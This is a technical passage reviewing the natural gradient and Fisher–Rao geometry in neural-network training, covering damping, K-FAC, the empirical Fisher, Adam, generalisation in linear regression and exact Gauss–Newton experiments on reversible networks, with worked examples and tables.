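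Training also adds noise, because it usually estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Suppose the coin tosses arrive one by one, with x = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the t-th step has size 1/t. The natural gradient then moves p, the estimated probability of heads, by (x − p)/t, which makes p the running average of the tosses. Its variance is the smallest that Rao's bound allows. Amari proved more generally that, with these step sizes, the natural gradient sees each example only once but is asymptotically as accurate as the best estimate from all the examples together.

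That result is a weaker argument for the Fisher–Rao metric than it seems. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* lists several caveats and proves that, for quadratic losses, plain stochastic gradient descent has the same asymptotic speed if the weights are averaged over training. The natural gradient's remaining advantage is that it can recover faster from a poor starting point, which matters when training is short.

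### The same step in every coordinate system

The main argument for the natural gradient is that its steps don't depend on how the model is parameterised. For example, a single logistic unit that gives the label 1 a probability p can be parameterised by p or by the log-odds z = log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the true label is 1, the loss is −log p, and p = 0.01, so the model is confidently wrong.

The gradient with respect to z is p − 1 = −0.99, so a step of gradient descent in z raises z by 0.99η. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p) = 0.0099, this raises p by about 0.0098η. The gradient with respect to p is −1/p = −100, so a step of gradient descent in p raises p by 100η. The model and the loss are the same in both cases, but the second step changes p about 10,000 times as much as the first.

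The natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher matrix, which here is a single number. With z as the parameter, that number is 0.0099, so the step raises z by 100η and p by 0.99η. With p as the parameter, it is 1/0.0099, or about 101, and the step again raises p by 0.99η.

These figures are first-order approximations, and the agreement fails for longer steps. A step is a straight line in the coordinates used to take it, and a straight line in p is a curve in z. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2018) describes the update as an approximate solution of a differential equation. The exact solution is a path through the distributions that is the same in all coordinates. The usual update is the forward Euler method, which moves in a straight line along the path's starting direction for the whole step.

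The table shows where one natural-gradient step takes the logistic unit when it starts at p = 0.01. The last column shows where the unit ends up after following the exact path for a time η.

| Step size η | Straight step in p | Straight step in z | Along the Fisher–Rao shortest path | Exact path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
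| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.996 | 0.317 | 0.104 |

At η = 0.1 the model is still mostly wrong if the step is straight in p, and almost certain of the right answer if the step is straight in z. Moving along the shortest path gives the same result in every coordinate system at any step size, but it isn't necessarily closer to the exact path. (Changes of coordinates that only rescale, shift or mix the parameters linearly do no harm, because straight lines stay straight.)

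Finding the shortest path takes too much computation for most models, so Song and colleagues approximate it by adding a correction for its curvature. One version takes roughly as much computation as the plain update. An online overview, also titled *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, describes the tests. Fitting a gamma distribution in four parameterisations with the plain update produced four different training curves, while the corrected updates stayed closer to the exact, invariant ones. The corrected updates also trained networks on the MNIST images of handwritten digits in fewer iterations. These experiments measured training loss, so they support invariance as an aid to optimisation but don't test generalisation.

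Practical methods rarely take small steps, and Song and colleagues note that learning rates are usually close to 1. The geometric derivation gives no obvious reason why such long steps should make good progress. For the usual losses, however, F equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the curvature of the loss. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* explains that a natural-gradient step with η = 1 then goes to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss, much like a step of Newton's method. When large natural-gradient steps train a network quickly, the reason may therefore be that F approximates curvature, rather than that it measures distance between predictions.

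Invariance doesn't require the Fisher metric either, as the previous section showed. Grosse gives the squared difference between a network's outputs as an alternative, and notes that most algorithms can use such alternatives.

### Damping: adding a Euclidean penalty back

For a large network, the exact F is too big to store and often has no inverse, so practical methods replace it. The table shows the first-order increase in the logistic unit's p from 0.01 under three replacements.

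| Method | Replacement for F | Step in z | Step in p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.0098η | 100η |
| Natural gradient | none | 0.99η | 0.99η |
| Damped natural gradient | F + 0.01 | 0.49η | 0.99η |
| Empirical Fisher | squared gradient for the training label | 0.01η | 0.01η |
| Adam, first step | square root of that squared gradient | 0.0099η | η |

Damping replaces F with F + ρI, where I is the identity matrix and ρ is a positive number. The derivation gives this matrix if the step has two penalties, ½ δᵀFδ for the change in predictions and ½ ρ|δ|² for the change in weights. In directions where F is much larger than ρ, the update is close to the natural gradient. Where F is much smaller, it is close to gradient descent with step size η/ρ, so a large enough ρ brings the whole update close to gradient descent.

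The Euclidean part makes the step depend on the coordinates again. In the table, the same ρ halves the step in z but hardly changes the step in p, because F is about 0.01 in z and 101 in p.

Practical methods still need damping. The quadratic approximation is reliable only near the current weights, and where F is tiny its inverse can produce enormous steps. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* reports that damped updates made much more progress than undamped ones, even when the undamped ones were rescaled to their best length. It also argues that no single ρ suits a whole training run, so ρ should adapt. Practical methods therefore penalise a mixture of Fisher and Euclidean distance, in proportions that may change during training.

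Another Euclidean choice arises when F has no inverse. Ay (2020), in *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning*, uses the Moore–Penrose generalised inverse and notes that in a model with surplus parameters the gradient no longer has a unique expression in terms of the weights. The earlier model, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, is an example. At a = b = 1, raising a by 0.02, b by 0.02, or each by 0.01 has the same effect on the product and the same Fisher length, to first order. The Moore–Penrose inverse gives the last of these changes because it has the shortest Euclidean length, and in other coordinates it could give another.

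### K-FAC: one layer at a time

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduces K-FAC, a method that makes the matrix F small enough to use. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of F has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that part using two matrices of a million entries each.

K-FAC saves computation by using the form of the gradient. Let a be the layer's input and g the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The gradient for the weight matrix is g aᵀ, so each entry of F is the average of a product of two entries of a and two entries of g. K-FAC approximates this by averaging the product of the a entries and the product of the g entries separately, then multiplying the two averages. The averages form two matrices, A from a and G from g, and the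 update to the layer's weights is −η G⁻¹(∇L)A⁻¹, which requires inverting only these small matrices. K-FAC also ignores or simplifies interactions between layers.

The replacement is exact when a and g are independent, as in ordinary linear regression, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose a logistic unit with one adjustable weight is trained on two examples, with inputs 3 and 1. It gives its prediction a probability of 99% on the first and 50% on the second. The averages of a² and g² are 5 and 0.13, so K-FAC estimates the Fisher information as 0.65, while the true value is 0.17. The K-FAC step is about a quarter as long as the natural-gradient step.

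Martens and Grosse report that a K-FAC update takes only several times as much computation as a plain stochastic gradient and reduces the loss much more. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* calls the method arguably one of the most prominent curvature approximations in deep learning. K-FAC has several variants, so two papers that use it may use different matrices.

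### The empirical Fisher's wrong scale

In the logistic unit, the empirical Fisher is the square of the gradient for the training label. A step that uses it raises p by pη, while the natural gradient step raises p by (1 − p)η. The empirical Fisher's step is therefore 99 times too short at p = 0.01 and 99 times too long at p = 0.99, when the model has almost nothing left to learn.

Both empirical-Fisher entries in the table are 0.01η, so the method is as invariant as the natural gradient. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* proves in general that the empirical Fisher transforms between coordinate systems in the same way as the true one. Invariance alone therefore does not guarantee a sensible step.

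The same paper gives an example in which updates using the empirical Fisher never settle. Let the loss be ½θ², with its minimum at 0. The true Fisher value is 1 and the empirical one is θ². With η = 0.1, the natural gradient takes θ from 10 to 9 and from 0.1 to 0.09. The empirical version takes it from 10 to 9.99, and from 0.1 to −0.9, well past the minimum.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the true one only when the model can represent the true distribution and there is enough data to find it. This is a stricter condition than the good fit to the data that defenders of the empirical Fisher rely on. In their logistic-regression examples, models with wrong assumptions classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the model with the right assumptions, but the two matrices agreed only for the latter. In a large network that fits every training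 label, the individual gradients are all close to zero, so the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes while the curvature of the loss generally does not.

Kunstner and colleagues also compared the Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices, with damping, on small linear problems. On one dataset the empirical Fisher was a good substitute for the Fisher. On another its steps had the wrong length, and on a third they sometimes pointed in almost the opposite direction to the natural gradient's.

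Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods based on the empirical Fisher often work because it corrects for noise. The average of the squared gradients is large in directions where the gradient varies a lot from example to example, so dividing by it shortens the steps in those directions. That may be useful, but it is unrelated to the distance between predictions. Estimating the true Fisher also takes no more computation, since drawing one label per example from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate.

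### How close Adam comes

Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Its inventors described the average of the squared gradients as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and some authors have since treated Adam as a natural gradient method that needs little compute.

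Adam only loosely resembles the natural gradient. It uses training labels, ignores all interactions between weights, relies on averages from earlier steps and takes a square root that the natural gradient doesn't have. The square root avoids the empirical Fisher's wrong scale, but as Kunstner and colleagues observe, it also cancels the size of the gradient and leaves mostly its sign. On its first step, Adam therefore moves every weight by about η, whatever the gradient's size. This is why the table has 0.0099η for a step in z and η for a step in p, a hundredfold difference due to the choice of coordinates.

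*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (Paka-Hegde, 2026) compares Adam with the exact natural gradient on four small problems, the largest of which is a network with 692 parameters. The comparison uses γ, the Fisher length of an update divided by the size of its first-order effect on the loss. Paka-Hegde interprets γ = 0 as perfect alignment with the natural gradient.

| Problem | Adam's γ, first step | Adam's γ, end | Steps to converge, natural gradient | Steps to converge, Adam |
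| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, well conditioned | 0.2 | 1,000 | 18 | 600 |
| Linear regression, badly conditioned | 0.08 | 100 | 44 | 1,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1.5 | 6 | 17 | over 2,000 |
| Small neural network | 3 | 1,000 | over 500 | under 500 |

Much of the growth in γ may not be due to misalignment. No update can have a γ below 1/√(∇Lᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L), the value for the natural gradient, and this minimum rises as the gradient shrinks. The logistic unit has only one parameter, so any update that lowers its loss is perfectly aligned with the natural gradient, yet its γ rises from 0.1 at p = 0.01 to 10 at p = 0.99. A well-trained model will therefore have a large γ under any optimiser, and we can learn little about Adam from the final values.

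The convergence counts are more informative, although Paka-Hegde chose the learning rates for stability, not speed. On the three problems without a hidden layer, the natural gradient converged in far fewer steps. On the neural network it oscillated, and Adam reached the lowest training loss. If that pattern holds for larger networks, Adam's success has little to do with Fisher–Rao geometry, and the many models trained with Adam are not evidence for it.

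## Linear models solved exactly: when the natural gradient generalises better

In linear regression there is an exact formula for which of many equally good fits to the training data the natural gradient reaches. Amari and colleagues used it to calculate whether the natural gradient generalises better than gradient descent. The answer depends on how noisy the labels are and on which features matter, and the Fisher–Rao geometry does not determine either of these.

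### The fit each method reaches

The model predicts θ·x for an input x with d features, each with mean zero. Each training label is the output of an unknown true model, θ*·x, plus noise with variance σ². There are n training examples, and γ = d/n is greater than 1. Training starts with the weights at zero and continues until the model fits every label. Each step multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix P, the preconditioner.

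Training then ends at the exact fit with the smallest θᵀP⁻¹θ. For gradient descent, P is the identity, so this is the fit with the shortest weight vector. For the natural gradient, P is the inverse of the population Fisher matrix. In this model the Fisher matrix is, up to scale, the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, so training ends at the fit with the smallest θᵀΣθ, which is the model's average squared output on new inputs.

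The Fisher matrix of a linear model is the same at all weights, so θᵀΣθ is, up to scale, the squared Fisher–Rao distance from the starting model. The natural gradient ends at the same fit as an explicit penalty on that distance would in the limit λ → 0. In general, the natural gradient's penalty on each step doesn't pull the model towards any fixed reference, but here it leads to the exact fit closest to the starting model.

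### One data point, worked through

Suppose there are two independent features with variances 4 and 1, and a single training example with x = (2, 1) and y = 2. Any weights (a, b) with 2a + b = 2 fit it exactly. Among these weights, gradient descent minimises a² + b² and ends at (0.8, 0.4). The natural gradient minimises 4a² + b² and ends at (0.5, 1). An intermediate method with preconditioner P = Σ^(−1/2) minimises 2a² + b² and ends at (0.67, 0.67).

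The risk is the average squared gap between the model's output and the true output on new inputs. Here it equals 4(a − a*)² + (b − b*)². The table gives the risk for two true models that both produce the label 2, and for a true model with a* = b* = 0, where the label is pure noise.

| Source of the label | Gradient descent | Intermediate | Natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True weights (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.89 | 2 |
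| True weights (0, 2) | 5.12 | 3.56 | 2 |
| Noise only, as a multiple of the squared noise | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Gradient descent attributes 1.6 of the label to the first feature and 0.4 to the second because the first is larger in this example. That is a good guess only if the first feature is the one that matters. The natural gradient attributes 1 to each, and its risk is 2 whichever feature matters.

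All of this requires the population Fisher. The sample Fisher of a single example is xxᵀ, which has no inverse. Its pseudo-inverse or a damped inverse only rescales the gradient, which always points along x, so training again ends at (0.8, 0.4). Amari and colleagues prove that whenever there are fewer examples than weights, preconditioning with the sample Fisher changes the speed and path of training but ends at the same fit as gradient descent. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) proves a similar result for methods such as gradient clipping, which change the gradient's length but not its direction.

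The error in an estimate of the population Fisher is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of unlabelled inputs, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs.

### Noisy labels favour the natural gradient

The risk at the end of training has two parts. Variance is the error from fitting the label noise, and bias is the error that would remain if the labels were clean.

No choice of P gives a lower variance than the natural gradient. Fitting noise adds a weight vector v to the model, which adds vᵀΣv to the risk. Every P gives a v that reproduces the noise on the training examples, and the natural gradient gives the one with the smallest vᵀΣv. For a large model, this minimum is σ²/(γ − 1). It equals the noise variance when there are twice as many weights as examples, and a tenth of the noise variance when there are eleven times as many.

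Gradient descent's disadvantage depends on how unequal the feature variances are. If half the features have 20 times the variance of the other half and γ = 2, the formula of Amari and colleagues gives a variance of 2.35σ² for gradient descent and σ² for the natural gradient. If all features have the same variance, the two methods are identical.

The natural gradient has a similar advantage when the linear model can't represent the true relationship. If the label also depends on features missing from the model, and these are independent of the features it includes, their contribution acts like extra label noise. In the example with a ratio of 20, each unit of this hidden signal adds 3.35 units of risk under gradient descent and 2 under the natural gradient.

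The natural gradient is less robust to altered inputs, however. Shifting an input by a vector of length 0.1 changes a linear model's output by at most 0.1 times the length of θ, and gradient descent finds the exact fit with the shortest θ. In the one-point example, the largest possible change is 0.089 for gradient descent and 0.112 for the natural gradient. The natural gradient minimises the average output on ordinary inputs, which limits the damage from wrong labels but allows large weights on features that rarely vary, so altering those features can change the output more.

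### Clean labels: it depends on the true model

Amari and colleagues treat the true weights as random and prove that the preconditioner P that minimises bias is the matrix of the weights' average squares and products, provided this matrix shares its principal directions with Σ. In Bayesian terms, the fit with the smallest θᵀP⁻¹θ is the most probable one if the true weights are normally distributed with covariance P. Gradient descent therefore suits problems where all weights have about the same size, while the natural gradient suits problems where high-variance features have small weights, so that every feature contributes equally to the output. No preconditioner is best for every problem, because the best choice depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in advance.

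Amari and colleagues study the cases in between by letting the average square of a true weight be proportional to v^r, where v is the variance of its feature. On average, all weights are equally large at r = 0, and all features contribute equally at r = −1. They prove that gradient descent has the lower bias when r is above some crossover point r* between −1 and 0, and the natural gradient does when r is below it. With γ = 2 and two equally common feature variances, r* is −1/2, whatever the ratio between the variances.

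The next table applies their formulas to a variance ratio of 20, with γ = 2. It gives the bias as a percentage of the true output's variance, so always predicting zero would score 100%.

| r | Gradient descent | Natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 21% | 50% |
| −1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 117% | 50% |

The natural gradient rescales all directions to equal variance and treats them alike. Since n examples determine a fraction n/d = 1/γ of these directions, its bias is always 1 − 1/γ of the output variance. Gradient descent does much better when the high-variance features carry the signal, but it can do worse than a model that learned nothing when they don't.

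With noise, gradient descent has the lower total risk at r = 0 in this example only if the variance of the true output is more than about 4.7 times the noise variance. Whether real problems tend to have r above or below the crossover is an empirical question that a proof about the metric can't settle.

### Mixing the two methods, and stopping early

If one method has lower variance and the other has lower bias, a mixture of the two may have lower risk than either. In the one-point example with true weights (1, 0), the intermediate method has the lowest risk of the three when the noise variance is between 4.6 and 20. Amari and colleagues prove that, when the true weights are equally large on average, the variance falls steadily as the method moves from gradient descent towards the natural gradient. The bias rises over at least part of this range, and over all of it in their simulations.

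One of the mixtures they analyse is damping. Damping the population Fisher changes the final fit and so trades off bias and variance, while damping the sample Fisher doesn't change the final fit in this model.

Early stopping weakens the case for the natural gradient. Variance grows throughout training, so stopping early reduces it for every method, and the natural gradient's protection against noise matters less. In the one-point example with true weights (1, 0) and a noise variance of 16, the risk at the end of training is 11.2 for gradient descent and 10 for the natural gradient. If each method stops at its best moment, about a quarter of the way to the exact fit, gradient descent has the lower risk, 3.25 compared with 3.6.

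The advantage for misaligned signals is more robust to early stopping. Amari and colleagues prove that when every method stops at its best time, the natural gradient still has the lowest bias at r = −1, and gradient descent still has lower bias than the natural gradient at r = 0.

Amari and colleagues also study kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features computed from the input. With n training examples, a damped natural gradient takes about log n steps to reach the best error rate that any method can guarantee, while gradient descent takes a number of steps that grows as a power of n. In one case covered by the theorem, the power is 2/3, so with 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, the natural gradient takes 9 steps and gradient descent takes 464. The final error rate is the same, so the result is about speed. It also assumes that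 the population matrix is known. In the same case, about n² log n unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the matrix, which is close to a billion for 10,000 examples. Their simulations agreed with the theory about when strong or weak damping helps, but they call the trend fragile and sensitive to settings.

### Tests on small networks

Amari and colleagues checked whether neural networks follow the same pattern, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They split each training set in half and trained a "teacher" network on one half. A "student" network with one hidden layer then learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs on examples from the other half, with a squared-error loss. This let them control the noise and task difficulty, which ordinary labelled data doesn't allow. They estimated the population Fisher from 100,000 unlabelled images, some of them made by cropping and flipping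 the originals. They compared the methods once the training error was below 0.2% of its starting value.

- *Label noise.* The student had 80 hidden units and 1,024 training examples. As the researchers added noise to the teacher's outputs, both methods got worse, and gradient descent got worse faster.
- *A truth the student can't represent.* The teacher was a deeper network, ResNet-20, and the researchers trained it for different lengths of time. The longer they trained it, the harder it was for the student to imitate, and eventually the natural gradient generalised better.
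- *Misalignment.* The teacher was a copy of the untrained student, shifted in a direction that depended on the student's Fisher matrix and on a number r between 0 and −1. The natural gradient generalised better when r was low enough.

Using fewer unlabelled images moved the results towards those of gradient descent, and some mixtures of the two methods beat both, as in the linear model.

These experiments are good tests of the theory, since three separate manipulations moved the results in the predicted direction. They are weaker evidence for using the natural gradient in practice, because the networks were tiny, the noise was a random shift in a teacher's numerical outputs rather than the wrong class labels of a real dataset, and training continued to a near-exact fit. With early stopping, the natural gradient did worse than gradient descent on CIFAR-10 at every level of label noise tested.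 The effect of misalignment under early stopping was reproducible with synthetic data but reportedly hard to observe in networks trained on real data.

### What whitening removes

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) reach a more negative conclusion about second-order methods in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They show that, for linear least squares, Newton's method gives the same predictions at every step as gradient descent on whitened data, which is data rescaled so that every direction has the same variance. The sample Fisher is the curvature matrix in this case, so the result also covers the natural gradient.

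Their main theorem covers any model with a fully connected first layer whose initial weights are random with no preferred direction. When gradient descent trains such a model, its predictions depend on the inputs only through K, the matrix of inner products between pairs of examples, which measures how similar they are. If there are no more examples than features, whitening makes all examples equally dissimilar, and K becomes the identity matrix. If the training and test inputs are whitened together in this case, K has no information about which training images a test image resembles, and the model predicts no better than chance.

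When there are more examples than features, whitening removes only part of the information about the inputs that can influence the predictions. Wadia and colleagues measure this information by counting how many numbers are enough to store it. For 1,000 examples with 500 features, their formulas give about 375,000 numbers before whitening and 250,000 after. For 10,000 examples with the same number of features, the reduction is under 3%.

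This is compatible with the finding that the sample Fisher ends at the gradient-descent fit, because the two results concern different moments in training. Whitening with only the training inputs leaves the final linear fit unchanged but alters the order in which the model learns. Gradient descent learns a direction with variance v at a rate proportional to v. By the time it has learned 95% of a direction with variance 10, it has learned only 3% of one with variance 0.1. If the high-variance directions carry signal and the low-variance ones mostly noise, stopping at that point gives a good model. On whitened data the model learns both at the same rate, so no stopping time separates the signal from the noise.

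On CIFAR-10, whitening lowered the test accuracy of networks without convolutions by about 20 percentage points, even with ten times as many examples as features. For a small convolutional network trained on 10,240 images, undamped Gauss–Newton reached its best validation loss in about a hundredth as many steps as gradient descent, but its test loss was higher. With moderate damping, Gauss–Newton took fewer steps and had a lower test loss than gradient descent. The damage therefore comes from removing all the differences in scale, and an equal mixture of the two matrices kept enough of them to avoid it.

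### Depth stops mattering

The natural gradient's independence from the parameterisation is usually considered an advantage. Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021) point out in *Depth Without the Magic* that it can also be a disadvantage, because the parameterisation is one source of useful inductive bias in gradient descent.

Their first example is a classifier with one weight per feature. If each weight is written as a product of two numbers, the classifier can still represent the same functions, but gradient descent tends towards solutions in which most weights are near zero. In the limit of small steps, the natural gradient follows the same path with or without the factorisation, so the factorisation does not give it this bias.

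Kerekes and colleagues compared the natural gradient with gradient descent on data with 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered. With fewer examples than features, gradient descent on the factorised model reached up to 90% accuracy. The natural gradient with the sample Fisher performed at chance. Using the population Fisher instead improved its accuracy a lot, but it still did worse than gradient descent, even with more examples than features.

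Their theory implies that the natural gradient, computed with the pseudo-inverse, should approach the minimum-norm least-squares fit to the labels. With 500 such examples, a standard calculation gives that fit an accuracy of about 66%. Something other than implicit bias, such as the random starting weights or numerical error, may therefore explain part of the failure to beat chance.

Their second example, matrix completion, has no such complication. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. If the rows (1, 2) and (3, ?) are proportional, for example, the missing entry must be 6. When a model writes the table as a product of two or more matrices, gradient descent tends to find solutions with this kind of simple structure. The natural gradient changes only the observed entries and leaves the missing ones at their starting values, however many matrices the model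 multiplies. Kerekes and colleagues searched widely over settings and found none in which the natural gradient did better than gradient descent.

This example also limits the claim that the smallest Fisher–Rao change is the safest. In the table that changes least from the starting point, nothing has been learned about the missing entries. Generalising to them requires an assumption about how entries are related, and here that assumption came from the parameterisation, which does not affect the metric.

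### What linear models leave out

Several later analyses relax the assumptions of Amari and colleagues, and each shows a way in which comparing only P = I and P = Σ⁻¹ is too narrow.

The function θᵀP⁻¹θ is limited to quadratic forms. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, calculate the exact risk of fits that minimise a much wider class of convex functions, and derive a lower bound on the risk for all such fits. The best function depends on the whole distribution of the true weights, not only on their average squares. In the one-point example, minimising |a| + |b| gives exactly (1, 0), which is perfect if the true model uses only the first feature but has a risk of 8 if the truth is (0, 2). In one of their cases, where the features have equal variance and the true weights are normally distributed, the quadratic choice is optimal, and gradient descent and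 the natural gradient coincide.

Training on the full dataset also adds no noise of its own. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, study a quadratic loss in which each step uses a noisy estimate of the gradient from a batch of examples. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so in a direction with curvature 0.01 it multiplies both the signal and the batch noise by 100. It recovers from a bad starting point faster, but it adds variance. Dang and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can therefore be better for small batches and Newton's method for large ones, even when both use their best learning rate and momentum. In the model of Amari and colleagues, by contrast, preconditioning reduces the variance due to *label* noise. The two results are compatible, but of these two kinds of noise, only label noise favours the natural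 gradient.

The theory also describes only the end of training for very large models, not runs of finite length. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, proves upper bounds on the generalisation error of damped Gauss–Newton after a finite number of steps, for wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values. The bounds are tighter when the smallest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix stays large during training. Upper bounds can't show whether gradient descent would have done better or worse.

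The most serious omission in linear models is feature learning. Their features are fixed, whereas a neural network learns its own, which changes its Fisher matrix during training. Amari and colleagues note that the natural gradient with the population Fisher can move a network's weights far from their starting values, so a linear approximation around those values is least reliable for this method.

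Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, analyse two simple models that learn features. In one, a two-layer linear network must find the few unknown combinations of the inputs that the labels depend on. Suppose the true combination is the sum of two features with variances 4 and 1, and the first layer starts near zero. The first step of gradient descent moves that layer's weights along (4, 1), about 31 degrees from the correct direction, (1, 1), because the gradient contains the input covariance as a factor. K-FAC multiplies by the inverse covariance for each layer, which moves the weights along (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can be very slow at this task even when the variances are only mildly unequal, and that a variant of K-FAC avoids the problem.

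This result is the best theoretical case for preconditioning in a model that learns features, but it only partly supports the Fisher–Rao metric. Zhang and colleagues derive their method by correcting the fault in gradient descent, without approximating the Fisher matrix, and in their simulations full second-order methods were much slower and less stable than K-FAC. If the benefit came from measuring steps by the change in predictions, the more exact methods should have done better.

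## Training neural networks with nearly exact natural gradients

Linear models leave out feature learning, so only experiments on real networks can show whether the natural gradient still helps when the features change. Most of these experiments use damping and an approximation such as K-FAC, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the Fisher–Rao geometry or from the approximation. Three recent studies computed the natural-gradient step almost exactly, two of them on networks with around 150 million weights, and their results seem to conflict. The method needed less than a fifth as many steps as its best rival on language models, but it stalled on photographs and generalised much worse than Adam on arithmetic. A fourth study used K-FAC but added a penalty that may fix such failures. None of the four tested robustness to altered inputs or wrong labels.

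### An exact step on reversible networks

The Gauss–Newton step solves Jδ = −ηε for the weight change δ, where η is the step size, ε is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs on the current batch, and J holds the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The step therefore moves the outputs in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Solving the equation directly is infeasible for a large network because J is too big. For the largest network in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024), J would have about 460 trillion entries.

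They avoid J by using reversible networks. Each layer splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = u + W₁ σ(V₁v)

v′ = v + W₂ σ(V₂u′)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The V matrices are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the W matrices. Given u′ and v′, one can recover v by subtraction, and then u. The same trick translates a desired change in the final output into the change that any earlier layer would have to make. Since the W matrices enter linearly, finding weights that produce this change is an ordinary least-squares problem. Each layer supplies an equal share of the total, and the whole step takes about as much computation as gradient descent.

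Buffelli and colleagues trained a network with 12 million weights on MNIST and one with 147 million on CIFAR-10, using the usual classification loss. In the first test, they trained on 1,024 randomly chosen images and used all of them at every step. Gauss–Newton reduced the training loss much faster than Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The second test used the full datasets in batches of 1,024. Gauss–Newton started well and then stalled, while Adam reached lower training and test losses. In a run of 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10, Gauss–Newton's training loss never fell below its level at 50 passes, and it started to rise after 150. Even SGD overtook it. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this failure, because the method did badly on its own training data.

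The likely cause is that each step fits its own batch too closely. Buffelli and colleagues measured the loss on a batch just before and after the step computed from it. Gauss–Newton reduced that loss far more than Adam or SGD did, and the difference lasted for 80 passes, but the progress on each batch didn't carry over to the others.

The coin from the earlier sections shows how this can happen. A natural-gradient step of size η moves the estimated probability of heads a fraction η of the way to the share of heads in the batch. At η = 1 the step discards everything learned from earlier batches. With a fair coin and batches of 1,024 tosses, the estimate then fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points throughout training. At η = 0.1 the fluctuation falls to 0.4 points. Buffelli and colleagues found that smaller steps didn't help the networks, so this fluctuation can't be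 the whole problem. Weight decay had a minimal effect, and damping, dropping the smallest singular values or adding noise to the matrix still left Gauss–Newton behind Adam.

Unlike the coin, a large network also has more weights than a batch of data can determine. A batch of 1,024 images constrains at most about 3 million of the 147 million directions in which the weights can move, so countless weight changes have the same effect on the batch but different effects on other images. Buffelli and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the choice among these changes doesn't alter the loss on the data used to compute the step. They point out that the choice could still affect generalisation, and that their equal split between layers may generalise differently from the standard choice, the shortest weight change.

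### Which metric the runs used

The paper treats Gauss–Newton and the natural gradient as equivalent, but for classification this holds only for the generalised form of Gauss–Newton, which includes the loss's second derivatives, H. The update that Buffelli and colleagues derive for reversible networks leaves H out, which is correct for squared error, where H is the identity. Their image experiments used the same formulas with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. As described, these runs therefore measured steps by the squared change in the raw output scores, not by the Fisher–Rao length of the change in predictions.

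The difference is large for confident predictions. Take the logistic unit from the earlier sections, with a true label of 1.

| Predicted probability of the true label | Rise in score, plain output metric | Rise in score, Fisher metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99η | 100η |
| 0.5 | 0.5η | 2η |
| 0.99 | 0.01η | 1.01η |

The Fisher step is 4 times as long as the plain step in the middle row and 101 times as long in the other two, so no single learning rate can make the two steps match in every row. The Fisher version would take much larger steps on confident predictions, which might worsen overfitting to each batch.

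The mismatch probably doesn't explain the stall, though. Buffelli and colleagues also ran two regression tasks, predicting properties of wines and superconductors. The two metrics coincide under squared error, the usual regression loss, yet Gauss–Newton was again fast on the full batch and stagnated on mini-batches.

### The lazy regime

Buffelli and colleagues blame the poor generalisation on "lazy" training, in which a network behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights:

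f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J₀(θ − θ₀)

The derivatives in J₀ act as fixed features, and training changes only how the network combines them, so the network is in effect one of the linear models of the previous section. In the opposite case, often called the rich or feature-learning regime, the features change to suit the data.

One way to tell the regimes apart is to track the neural tangent kernel, the matrix JJᵀ, during training. Its entry for two inputs measures how much a small gradient step on one changes the output for the other. If the kernel stays constant, training is lazy.

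The size of the starting weights can determine whether the linear approximation is accurate. In the model that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the kernel for an input of 1 is a² + b². Suppose training has to raise the product ab by 1. If a and b both start at 10, the kernel goes from 200 to 202, a change of 1%, so the approximation is excellent. If they both start at 1, the kernel doubles from 2 to 4, and the approximation is poor.

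In Buffelli and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, training with Gauss–Newton hardly changed the kernel or the network's internal representations of the images, whereas training with Adam changed both a lot.

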